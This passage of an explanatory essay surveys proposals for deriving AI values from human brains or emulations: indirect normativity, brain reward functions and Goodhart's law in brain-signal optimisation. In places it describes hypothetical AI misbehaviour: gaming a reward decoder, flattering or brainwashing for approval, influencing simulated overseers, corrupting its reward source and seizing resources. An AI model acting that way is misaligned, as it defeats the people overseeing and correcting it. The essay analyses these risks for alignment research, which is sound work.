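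2. **Find the decision algorithm that the brain implements.** This is a description of the brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices instead of neurons. It needs a translation $f$ from brain states to states of the algorithm. If $T$ moves the brain forward one step and $D$ moves the algorithm forward one step, then for every brain state $b$

$$f(T(b)) = D(f(b))$$

An algorithm passes this test if running the brain and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. Many algorithms could pass. Ku prefers one that greatly compresses the brain's causal workings, has coherent probabilities, makes choices that serve its preferences, and explains as much of the brain as possible.

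3. **Work out what its symbols mean.** The simplest ones refer to the person's own sensations. Logic and causation build up the rest, such as "whatever is causing these sensations".

4. **Identify its higher-order preferences.** These are preferences about what to value and how to decide. A drug addict who wishes he didn't want the drug has one.

5. **Derive the rational utility function.** This represents the values the person would reach by making better decisions according to those higher-order standards, without unrelated influences such as noise or chance associations. Ku's final version simulates every way the person might continue from now on. Each continuation gets a weight that depends on how well it meets the person's standards, how far it is still the same person, and how likely it is. A voting-like rule then combines the continuations' values.

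6. **Combine people.** Ku translates each person's values into terms of things in the world, so that they are comparable, and finds a compromise.

On this account, the woman's circuit is compassion if her own standards would keep its influence, and squeamishness otherwise. A reader asked whether the construction assumed emulations of a few mature people. Ku replied that she had imagined an all-knowing source of causal models, but that emulations would likely also suffice. An emulation would supply the model of the brain, but the construction would still need a model of the world, and Ku takes for granted the categories it uses.

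The theorem doesn't refute any of this, because step 2 adds normative assumptions. One of them, which Ku calls charity, requires among other things that choices serve preferences. This counts heavily against the reversed explanation, in which an ordinary person works against her own values nearly all the time. It doesn't count against the explanation in which she values exactly what she does, since her choices would then serve her preferences perfectly. Ku has to rely on matching and compressing the brain's internal workings to exclude that explanation. Charity can also mislead. Applied to Less Is More alone, it implies that three-year-olds want fewer treats, a mistake that only their behaviour elsewhere would correct.

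The construction also requires an impractical amount of computation, because it considers how a brain would respond to all possible inputs. A brain with only a thousand on–off inputs would have about $10^{301}$ possible inputs at a single moment, so having an emulation would hardly make the computation more feasible. Ku thinks that the only strictly uncomputable part is the measure of simplicity, and that an approximation of it would do, but she admits that the rest could be "super-duper exponentially exponential". She had automated tests for about 42% of the program's procedures, mostly the easier ones.

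One reader compared the construction to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer can run, and thought it might also be useful only as an ideal. Ku had made the comparison herself. She expects a practical AI to use shortcuts and ordinary data about people, and wants it to have an accurate idea of what the shortcuts are approximating. That is a fair defence of the definition, but if nobody can run it on even one person, nobody can check that it gives that person recognisable values.

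Its ethical assumptions are harder to defend. A reader asked how Ku could tell a distortion from a value, given that one person's bias may be another's taste and that people's distortions may be much of what makes them individual. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that the person's higher-order standards didn't govern, and that her method is neutral about what those standards are. This assumes that people have such standards and that the standards are definite enough to identify distortions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

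Others doubt that human preferences are the right target. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that some people are sadists. Ku's method would remove cruel desires only if they conflicted with the sadist's own higher-order standards.

### Values as concepts with feelings attached

Sotala looks for values in the feelings attached to a person's concepts, rather than in her standards for judging them. He defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function (its estimates of future reward) by carrying a positive or negative feeling, which varies with context. An animal can't learn a separate estimate for every situation it might meet, so it has to group similar situations.

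If four different places all reliably lead to food, an animal would do well to form one concept that covers them all, and that concept would acquire some of the good feeling that comes from eating. Sotala finds a parallel in DeepMind's 2015 program for playing Atari games. When it played *Space Invaders*, it formed similar representations of some screens that looked quite different, because they were worth about the same. This illustrates how rewards can shape concepts, but it's hardly evidence about human morality.

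A concept can keep its appeal after the original reward has gone. Sotala counts such concepts as intrinsic values, while an instrumental value fades once it stops leading to the reward. Engineers could test the difference directly in an emulation. If a woman learned to value honesty because people praised her for it, they could run her emulation for a simulated year in which honesty never earned praise, and see whether she still felt good about it. This would show how strong her attachment was, although she might want to be honest even if the good feeling faded.

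The definition also helps an AI infer what people would value when circumstances change. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above his land to an indefinite height. After the invention of aircraft, Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A list of landowners' earlier preferences would have implied that every flight over their land was trespassing. An AI that knew what people liked about owning land could have predicted that they would lose little by letting planes pass over it.

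Sotala suggests that an AI could first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. Where her feelings conflicted, it could imitate how people settle moral conflicts, by considering one side after another until one feels right. But the result could depend on which conflict it settled first. Sotala also raises the possibility of letting the AI nudge someone towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy, provided her current values allow it. How the AI asked for permission would then matter a great deal.

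The theorem also applies to this definition, because Sotala's preference for liking over wanting is a normative assumption. He also concedes that his framework isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

### Running the person instead of reading her

In 2012, Paul Christiano proposed a way to avoid labelling the brain at all. *Indirect normativity*, an entry in a wiki for the effective altruism movement, defines the general approach as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Indirect decision theory* puts the idea in one line:

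$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge world } w \text{ to be after an idealised process of reflection}$$

Christiano (2012) tried to make this precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he summarised the proposal as putting an emulation of a human in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and adopting whatever values the emulation eventually decides on. The resources include an unlimited computer, which the simulated person could use to create a pleasant place to live, make copies of herself or others for company, and spend as long as necessary on the problem. At the end, the process outputs a number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible.

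The AI only has to reason about how the simulation would turn out, not run it, much as a person can be sure that a friend would disapprove of torture without asking. Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

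The woman works out her own values, so engineers don't have to find them among her circuits. If compassion and squeamishness both affect her, she can spend a century working out which is which. The method still relies on a normative assumption that her final output is what she values and not another mistake. Whoever designs the environment also influences the result.

Ku objects that Christiano simulates the whole person, including their biases. The emulations might grow wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots, slowly go mad in such strange surroundings, or turn into different people. She would rather isolate the reasoning about values and extrapolate only that. But her final version also simulates a person's possible continuations, because she found the brain too messy for anything more direct. Unlike Christiano, she gives less weight to continuations that have gone wrong,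 which requires a definition of going wrong.

Readers of *Formalizing value extrapolation* pointed out other ways the person could fail. Someone shut in a box for years to answer a moral question might answer wrongly out of spite. With unlimited computing power, she might spend eternity on simulated pleasures instead of answering. She might decide that simulated people matter more than biological ones, because she would be simulated herself. Christiano himself noted that anyone who found an infinitely powerful computer would realise that her situation was hypothetical, and that this could change her moral views about hypothetical people.

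Another reader argued that an AI might be unable to use the goal even if the definition was perfect. Christiano's definition recovers the person from brain-imaging data by searching through all possible models. Suppose somebody replaced the data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. An unlimited search could still recover the data, so the definition would pick out the same person and the same conclusions. But a real AI would learn nothing from the hash, not even that she opposed torture. Christiano replied that the AI could use what people understand about one another, or ask them. A working emulation would weaken this objection considerably, because the AI could watch her deliberate for a while instead of trying to deduce everything from a scan.

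More worryingly, the AI might influence the simulated people's conclusion without sending them a message. If they predict the AI's behaviour while deciding what goal to give it, its dispositions affect their decision. For example, they might give an easy goal to an AI that would cooperate only if its goal was easy to achieve. The reader who raised this problem thought at first that it was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

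The reply was that an AI can't influence people who ignore it. The simulation should accept no input, and nobody inside should run a copy of the AI, for the same reason they shouldn't run any other dangerous AI. The objector agreed this was a good point. But Christiano had wanted the simulated people to be free to do anything, including simulating the AI and watching it reason about them before they chose its reward. They might need to do that to control it. So the protection lasts only while they keep the AI out, and after that their safety depends on whether they understand it well enough.

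Engineers training an AI on the emulated woman's judgments would have less protection than that. She has to read the AI's answers to judge them, so she can't ignore everything it produces. The engineers could isolate her while she worked out general principles and let her see the AI's answers only afterwards, or never. If she never saw them, the engineers would be training the AI on a document, much as companies already do, and someone else would have to decide what her principles implied for a particular answer about a dying father.

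## Copying the brain's reward function instead of recording its output

Over decades, the emulated woman acquired her views on what to tell a dying man, while her brain was producing rewards of its own. Sugar tasted good, burns hurt, and her mother's smile felt better than her mother's frown. Engineers could try to copy the rule that generates such reactions, rather than record her reactions to an AI's answers, and build that rule into the AI so that it reacts for itself.

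Programmers call this kind of rule a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann used the term for what a person values, but here it means the rule that trains her, and her adult values are one result of that training.

### Her reactions or its own

Suppose engineers record the woman's pleasure when she eats after a long day and train a household robot on the recording. The robot learns to bring her dinner. If they instead copy the rule that makes food pleasant to a hungry person and connect it to the robot's battery, the robot learns to keep itself charged, and its reward doesn't depend on whether she eats.

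The two rewards have different inputs:

$$r_{\text{recorded}} = d(s_{\text{her}}(x)) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{copied}} = \rho(x, h_{\text{AI}})$$

In the first reward, $d$ is the decoder and $s_{\text{her}}(x)$ is the woman's brain activity in situation $x$. In the second reward, $\rho$ is the copied rule and $h_{\text{AI}}$ is the AI's internal state. The woman affects the second reward only if she is part of the situation and the rule responds to people.

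So most human drives would be useless or harmful in an AI. The useful ones are social drives, which respond to how other people feel. An AI trained on the woman's reactions would learn to write answers about the dying father that she approves of, and the father would matter only as far as she reacted to him. If the AI instead had a working copy of her sympathy, it would be rewarded when it believed the father and his family were better off, whether or not anyone reviewed the answer.

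This would help where she misses something the AI notices. But the AI would also have its own wishes, and if they conflicted with hers, it would have less reason to give way to her.

### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked for years on what such a rule might contain. He expects that someone will eventually build AI that learns as the brain does, and he thinks the programmers won't know what reward function to give it. He also expects language models to stall before they reach general intelligence by his definition. That forecast looks less likely after the progress of 2026, but the choice of reward function matters for any AI that learns mainly from reward.

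*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (Byrnes, 2026) presents a theory that divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts with almost no useful knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem is mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, two old structures deep in the brain. Genes largely specify its circuits, which supply the rewards and reflexes that shape what the rest of the brain learns. Byrnes estimates that roughly 96% of the brain learns from scratch.

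This leaves the puzzle of how the steering subsystem can respond to learned concepts. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives an example in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. If he makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, he feels ashamed. The bad feeling comes largely from the steering subsystem, but no circuit specified by the genes could contain the concept of a scientist.

Byrnes's answer is that the brain contains hundreds or more small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular steering signal. Take laughter, which may have evolved as a sign that rough play isn't a real attack:

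1. An innate circuit makes a baby laugh when it detects slight danger but no serious threat, as in tickling.
2. A Thought Assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem. It strengthens its connections to the ones whose activity predicts laughter.
3. As the child's understanding grows, those neurons come to represent more abstract things, such as an awkward silence or a pun.
4. The predictor now responds to a joke, and its output lets the old tickling circuit respond too.

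Some biological evidence fits this picture. In rodents, small groups of cells in the hypothalamus control aggression, and others control parenting. Marblestone points out that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect detailed evolved instructions to be. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its centre for learning associations.

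Byrnes also argues that if programmers gave MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, a reward of zero for everything, it would act at random forever and never develop a sense of justice. This is a good argument that a learner needs some source of motivation, but it doesn't show that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain all of it. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, think that the cortex has specialised abilities from birth. If they are right, a copy of the steering subsystem would leave out part of what evolution supplied.

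### The salt-starved rat

The clearest case of an innate rule that changes with the body comes from rats. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reported that a cue the rats had learned to hate could become attractive almost at once. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) describes the experiment. The rats had never been short of salt. Now and then a small stick came out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats came to loathe the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall.

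The experimenters then injected the rats with two chemicals that make a rat feel severely short of salt. The next time the stick appeared, without any salt water, the rats ran over, jumped on it and gnawed it. They had never tasted salt while they needed it, so they couldn't have learned from experience that salt would now taste good.

Dopamine neurons show a similar reversal. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a 2019 study of rats, a salty taste normally lowered the neurons' activity below its resting level. After the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models such effects by giving a reinforcement-learning agent a drive that tracks how far its body is from a healthy balance.

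A simple rule of this type rewards whatever brings the body closer to its ideal state:

$$r = |h - h^*| - |h + x - h^*|$$

Here $h$ is the rat's salt level, $h^*$ is the ideal level and $x$ is the salt it eats. If the ideal is 10, a rat already at 10 that eats 3 units gets a reward of $0 - 3 = -3$, while a rat at 5 that eats the same amount gets $5 - 2 = 3$. An engineer who had the rule could calculate both rewards without recording a salt-starved rat.

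Mineault and colleagues hope that rewards that shrink as an AI gets more of something would also make AI safer. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. An AI that got less reward from each extra paperclip might stop. But it might also take control of the world's steel to make sure it never ran short.

The formula doesn't fully explain the rats' behavior, because it gives a reward only when they eat salt, and they ran to the stick before tasting any. Byrnes suggests that the stick triggers the same prediction, roughly "salt is coming", whether or not the rat needs salt. A hardwired circuit then makes that prediction attractive if the rat needs salt and repulsive if it doesn't.

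Another experiment seems to contradict this. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain.

Byrnes thinks the delay may explain the difference, because on his account predictions about the body fade within seconds. The salt water arrived the moment the stick withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In a related experiment, rats that had trained while hungry still pressed the food lever eagerly when they were full, but didn't go on to open the flap.

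If this is right, an engineer who copied the rule for salt or thirst would have only part of the mechanism. The behaviour also depends on which predictions reach the rule and how far into the future they extend. An AI that plans months ahead using a rule that evolved to respond to the next few seconds might not behave much like the animal the rule came from.

### The songbird and its tutor

Some rewards depend on something the animal has to learn first. A young songbird memorises the song of an older bird, its tutor, and then practises thousands of times. Mineault and colleagues describe how the young bird's dopamine neurons fire a burst when its own song sounds better than expected and fire less when it sounds worse, with millisecond precision. Brain areas that learned the tutor's song evaluate the young bird's singing and pass the result to the dopamine neurons.

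The bird therefore rewards itself and does not need food or praise after each attempt. The reward also depends on who is present. Marblestone explains that the error signals are strong when the bird practises alone, but the same circuits suppress them when it sings to a mate.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to care about something as abstract as honesty, because it shows that old dopamine circuits can judge behavior against a standard that the genes don't contain. But two birds with identical genes and different tutors would learn different songs, so engineers who copied the innate rule would still have to choose a tutor. If they copied the finished standard from an adult's brain instead, they would get one individual's song, including any mistakes.

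Mineault and colleagues say nobody knows how the human brain builds learned rewards, such as money or beauty, out of innate ones. They think human brains may score abstract things much as songbirds score songs, but the detailed evidence comes from the birds.

### Sympathy, approval and their opposites

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) is part of a long effort to work out the rules behind human social feelings, partly in the hope of using them in AI. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes that a "compassion / spite circuit" in the hypothalamus produces some of the most important of these feelings. The circuit's cell groups are hypothetical.

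*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) is Byrnes's fullest account so far of how an AI might use such drives. It describes four rewards, which depend on whether someone seems to be a friend or an enemy and whether that person's feelings are about oneself.

| | Friend | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| The other person's feelings in general | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good |
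| The other person's feelings about oneself | Approval Reward: being liked feels good | Provocation Reward: annoying them feels good |

An AI could probably do without the two rewards for enemies. Programmers might fix the setting at "friend" for everyone. Byrnes thinks sympathy for the victim is enough to make an AI oppose a bully, without any spite. But he worries that an AI incapable of spite might be worse at simulating how people feel, and its sympathy would depend on that simulation.

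Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous, because a powerful AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap them down and drug them. Approval Reward counteracts this, because in people it leads to pride, respect for others' wishes and a habit of following norms. But it also brings back the problem that copying drives seemed to avoid, since Byrnes thinks that an AI motivated by immediate approval would flatter people, and that one motivated by their eventual approval would brainwash them.

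Byrnes looks for a solution in how people come to take pride in things. Someone might become a proud wine expert because he wants to impress friends who admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and so comes to admire others who know about it. Byrnes prefers the second route for AI, since seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He would give the AI a strong dislike of confusion and hope that this grew into pride in finding and sharing the truth, even when people didn't want to hear it.

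To build this, programmers would need to find the AI's concepts of human emotions, make sure the AI used them when it thought about people, and connect them to its rewards. Byrnes suggests letting the AI watch many videos of people and then talk with real ones, whose approval it would learn to want.

Byrnes has little confidence in all this, and he expects even his favourite plan, the truth-seeking AI, to fail. In December 2025, *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025) described his biggest concern about the approach, that social instincts may only work well in somebody who lives at human speed, in human society, among people of similar power. For example, a person tempted to lie may imagine getting caught, but a vastly more capable AI could be sure that it wouldn't be. By July 2026, he had come to think that pride in being honest could survive such an imbalance, but only if the programmers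 set it up correctly.

Nobody has tested the plan as a whole, so the case for it is mostly that some people turn out wise and kind. This shows that human drives can lead to good values in a human life, but not how often they would do so in a machine.

### Why the reward function is hard to identify

The plan also assumes that somebody can discover what the brain's rules are. Mineault and colleagues consider three ways to infer them.

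The first approach is to train artificial networks on many tasks and see which ones have internal activity most like the brain's. Each network is trained to reduce a loss function, which measures its error. If networks with one loss function matched the brain much better than the rest, the brain might be using a similar one.

So far, the comparisons haven't shown which model is best. The Brain-Score benchmark ranks models by how well they match brain recordings. Scores on nine visual datasets stayed roughly flat over the six years before the roadmap appeared in late 2024, while models improved rapidly on other benchmarks. Mineault and colleagues suggest that the models may be too alike, that the tests may not be sensitive enough to tell them apart, or that the scores may be so noisy that small changes in method reorder the rankings.

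Flat scores alone wouldn't prove that the method can't identify a loss function, but a study of language gives stronger evidence. One team compared networks trained to predict the next word with networks trained to translate German into English. Both predicted equally well how the brains of people who spoke only English responded to podcasts. Those listeners were presumably not translating German, so a good match doesn't show that the brain and the network have the same goal.

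Later experiments haven't removed this difficulty. Merlin and Toneva's results suggest that a match with the brain reflects something useful for language, but many different goals could produce that match. Even if researchers found the exact loss function of the visual cortex, they would probably learn little about kindness from it.

The second way uses reinforcement learning. Researchers could try to recover rewards from dopamine prediction errors, or use inverse reinforcement learning to infer them from behaviour. Existing inverse reinforcement learning methods work only on small problems and rely on doubtful assumptions about how rational people are, a weakness that the planner–reward theorem exposes. Mineault and colleagues think combining behaviour with brain data could help, but few researchers have tried it. Most human experiments also use simple gambling tasks, which reveal little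 about affection or the wish for recognition.

The third way is to study old drives that many species share. Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related animals with different social instincts. If one species is friendlier than a related one, the circuits that differ between them are good candidates for the cause, though the two species will differ in many other ways too.

Marblestone, who also co-wrote the roadmap, argues more broadly for mapping these circuits directly. He says AI researchers have largely mastered how to build networks and make them learn, but have barely explored what signals to train them on, and that the brain may contain a rich collection of such signals. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has already found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. Marblestone thinks that mapping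 the rest would take huge projects and probably more than a few years. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligent AI.

### What an emulation would add

Byrnes writes that a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, and an enormous amount of work to interpret it, might be enough to produce the detailed model of human emotions that his plan lacks. An emulation would supply that diagram in a form engineers could run.

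Engineers could also test his theory. They could trace the inputs to the emulated woman's dopamine neurons and find the groups of cells in her hypothalamus that respond to other people. They could then let her hear that a friend had received good news, and run the same minute again from the same snapshot with one of those groups silenced. If she still understood the news but no longer felt pleasure, that group would be a candidate for Sympathy Reward. They could repeat the test with someone she disliked, to see whether the response changed sign as predicted in the table.

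Bodily drives would be easier to copy, because engineers could set the emulation's salt level to a hundred different values, record the response to the same taste at each one, and fit the reward function to the results. This would work only if the emulation included hormones and other slow chemical signals.

Engineers would still have to separate what she was born with from what she learned. By adulthood, every Thought Assessor has had decades of training, so a circuit that responds to her friend's good news might come as much from her childhood as from her genes. An infant's brain would show the innate circuits more clearly. But to see what values those circuits lead to, engineers would have to simulate a whole childhood for the infant, and probably many.

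Copying the innate rule into an AI doesn't avoid this problem. The rule produced the woman's values only together with a human body, parents, friends and a culture, at the speed of a human life. Mineault and colleagues note that even identical twins can have very different lives. An AI with her sympathy and fear of disapproval, but without the years in which she learned when to ignore them, might give the son who asked about his father an answer she would find strange.

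The innate rules also include aggression and status-seeking, which Byrnes would rather leave out. Aggression might be fairly easy to remove if it has its own circuits, as it seems to in rodents. Status-seeking is harder to remove because, in his theory, it comes from Approval Reward, the drive that also makes people follow norms and take pride in being honest.

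## What happens when an AI optimises a brain signal

Whether engineers record the woman's reactions or copy the rule behind them, training pushes the AI to make a number as large as possible. That number may track her values well across ordinary answers but badly among the few that score highest, which training favours. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is better known than the version the economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975, writing about monetary policy.

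### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises all four.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the measure and the goal don't match perfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the woman's case, each reading would reflect her opinion of the answer plus whatever else affects the same circuits. The answer with the highest of a thousand readings would probably be good, but those other influences would probably have raised its reading too.

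Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure worked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the length of answers as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, however long they get. A decoder could make the same mistake with warmth. If she approved of ordinary answers that contained a kind phrase or two, the decoder might give its highest estimate to an answer that contained nothing but kind phrases.

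Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with the goal but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. Suppose good answers tend to be specific, and specific answers remind the woman of people she has known. Activity in her memory circuits would then correlate with approval. An AI could increase that activity by mentioning hospital corridors and old photographs, without giving better advice.

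In adversarial Goodhart, an agent games the measure. An AI with a good model of the decoder could search for wording that makes the decoder output "satisfied" for a bad answer. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this. They warned that their results might not hold for stronger models, and models have become far more capable since then.

### Misreading the signal and trusting the wrong one

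A high score can be wrong for two reasons. The decoder may misread the activity it is meant to measure, or it may read the activity correctly when the activity doesn't match her values. Let $a(x)$ be how strongly her chosen circuits actually respond to answer $x$, on the same scale as her values $v(x)$. Then

$$d(s(x)) - v(x) = \underbrace{[d(s(x)) - a(x)]}_{\text{decoding error}} + \underbrace{[a(x) - v(x)]}_{\text{signal error}}$$

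An emulation would reduce decoding error, partly because engineers could run it on each new answer instead of predicting the person's response. It would not reduce signal error, so an AI trained on signals from circuits that respond to flattery would still learn to flatter.

### The dispute over recognised happiness

An early dispute in AI safety was about this difference. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that recognition into more intelligent machines as the source of their rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

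Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was better than any human and wouldn't mistake a molecular picture for a happy person. Yudkowsky answered that the problem was what the machine would value, not whether it could tell the two apart. Examples of happy, smiling people fit several categories, including "happy people" and "smiling faces", and don't alone determine which one the machine will end up valuing.

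Hibbard's reply is a reasonable answer to crude decoding errors. AI systems can now easily tell a drawing of a smile from a happy person, and an emulation would let engineers read signals from the brain instead of relying on smiles. But his reply doesn't address signal error, because a machine could produce real happiness in ways that people would hate.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes a hypothetical, extremely powerful machine whose goal defines pleasure in terms of brain activity, as the "gloss" that certain hotspots in the brain add to a sensation. The machine might use drugs or surgery to add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel. If its goal were simply to maximise pleasure, it might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that each repeat one blissful experience forever. Its readings of pleasure would be accurate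 in both cases.

Hibbard later revised his position in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He still wants machines to learn human values statistically, because he thinks people can't describe their values adequately in rules, but he now discusses the danger that an AI will corrupt the source of its rewards. His solution is to judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so that an AI gains nothing by making people easier to please. An emulation would suit this well, since an old snapshot could act as the judge. However, the snapshot would still have the woman's original weaknesses, and an AI could learn to exploit those without changing her.

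### Pushing neurons past their natural range

Neuroscientists have already built systems that search for whatever excites a chosen part of the brain. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo published an experiment on V4, an area in the middle of the visual system. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they showed images to animals and to an artificial neural network, then matched the animals' neurons to units in the network. They then used the network to create images that it predicted would excite a chosen neuron far more than usual.

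The synthetic images didn't resemble natural objects, but on average they produced about 40% more activity than natural images did. The network was nearly 90% accurate at predicting responses to natural images, but only about 54% accurate for the synthetic ones. Optimisation had therefore moved into a range where the network was much less reliable. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes a V4 dataset of this kind, with recordings from three macaques shown 640 natural-looking images as well as synthetic ones.

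An optimiser can also work without a model of the neuron. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes experiments in which macaques looked at each image for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded a chosen site in the visual cortex. The firing rate served as the image's score, and an algorithm used the scores to generate the next batch of images. Engineers could run the same loop on an emulation without a decoder. This would eliminate decoding error, but the loop would still optimise for whatever makes the neuron fire most.

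*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment most relevant to written answers. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers trained a model to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the language network, a set of regions on the left side of the brain. For sentences left out of training, its predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.56.

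They then used the model to search about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted activity and the 250 with the lowest. In three new people, the high-scoring sentences produced a response 85.7% higher than ordinary sentences did, and the low-scoring ones a response 97.5% lower. When the researchers presented each kind of sentence in blocks to four other people, the response was 12.9% higher for the high-scoring sentences and 56.6% lower for the low-scoring ones, so the size of the increase depends on how it is measured.

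The sentences with the highest predicted activity included "Turin loves me not, nor will." and "Buy sell signals remains a particular." Those with the lowest included "We were sitting on the couch." Tuckute and colleagues found that surprising wording and grammatical form largely determined the response. They also tested two people on random sentences edited to raise the predicted activity, instead of searching for existing ones. The response rose by 57%, but the edited sentences often looked like lists of words.

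This is a good example of signal error. The activity really rose, so the model had not simply misread it, but an AI trained to maximise it would write very strange prose. Nobody claims that the language network measures how good a sentence is, so the result would be more worrying for the proposal if it came from a region that seems to track value.

*Towards generative AI-based fMRI paradigms* (Gallitto, Englert and colleagues, 2025) describes the design closest to training an AI. A reinforcement-learning program controlled the contrast and speed of a flickering checkerboard, and its reward was activity in the viewer's primary visual cortex, measured live. In ten people, it settled on maximum contrast within 35 trials. Its choice of speed was much less consistent, and for six of the ten it differed between two runs with the same person. The researchers suggest using the method to generate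 text, video or music that relieves pain or anxiety.

*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reported that synthetic images reliably activated the targeted visual regions in people. But *Modulating human brain responses via optimal natural image selection* (2023) found that the best natural images produced more activity than synthetic ones in three regions, two of which respond to written words. In face regions, images made with a model of the particular person worked better than images made with a group model or a model of someone else.

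*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* found that several different images could strongly excite the same neuron. Synthetic images that matched the neuron's best image more closely, pixel by pixel, produced only 55% as much activity. A reward signal could similarly give high scores to quite different answers and much lower scores to answers that look like the high-scoring ones.

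No published experiment appears to have shown people or animals stimuli that a program had optimised to excite a reward region, such as the vmPFC or the dopamine neurons. The nearest attempt concerns the amygdala, which responds to emotionally important events. In *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, Jang and Kragel (2025) used fMRI recordings of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer* to model their amygdala responses. They then generated images to raise the models' predicted responses, but tested the images only on the models. The models predicted real amygdala activity better than chance but weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.05.

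In a different kind of experiment, described by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, people in a scanner watched live activity from their own ventral tegmental area, which is rich in dopamine neurons. They tried to learn to raise it by thinking, without any specially designed stimulus. So there is good evidence that programs can find stimuli that drive visual and language areas, but no direct evidence that they can do the same for the circuits the proposal would use.

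### The best of a thousand answers

A simple calculation shows what selection does to even a fairly good signal. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 answers about the dying father, and engineers keep the one with the highest reading. Each reading is the answer's true value plus an error:

$$u = v + e$$

If $v$ and $e$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the reading $u$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the winning reading averages $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.58$.

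To find its true value, we can use a formula that Gao and colleagues prove for this case:

$$E[v \mid u] = u\,\frac{\text{Var}(v)}{\text{Var}(v)+\text{Var}(e)} = \frac{u}{2}$$

The winning answer is therefore worth about 2.29 on average, half its reading. The other half is error, because choosing the highest reading favours overestimated answers as well as good ones. The winning answer is still far better than the average answer, which is worth 0. If the AI wrote a million answers instead, both the true value of the winner and the overstatement would grow, with the best reading averaging about 6.88 and the answer's true value about 3.44.

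The same calculation shows how much an emulation might help. Suppose decoding error and signal error are independent and each account for half of the variance of $e$. Eliminating all decoding error would raise the true value of the best of 1,000 from 2.29 to 2.65. With no error of either kind, it would be 3.24. A perfect decoder would thus recover a little over a third of the value lost to error.

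### When rare errors win

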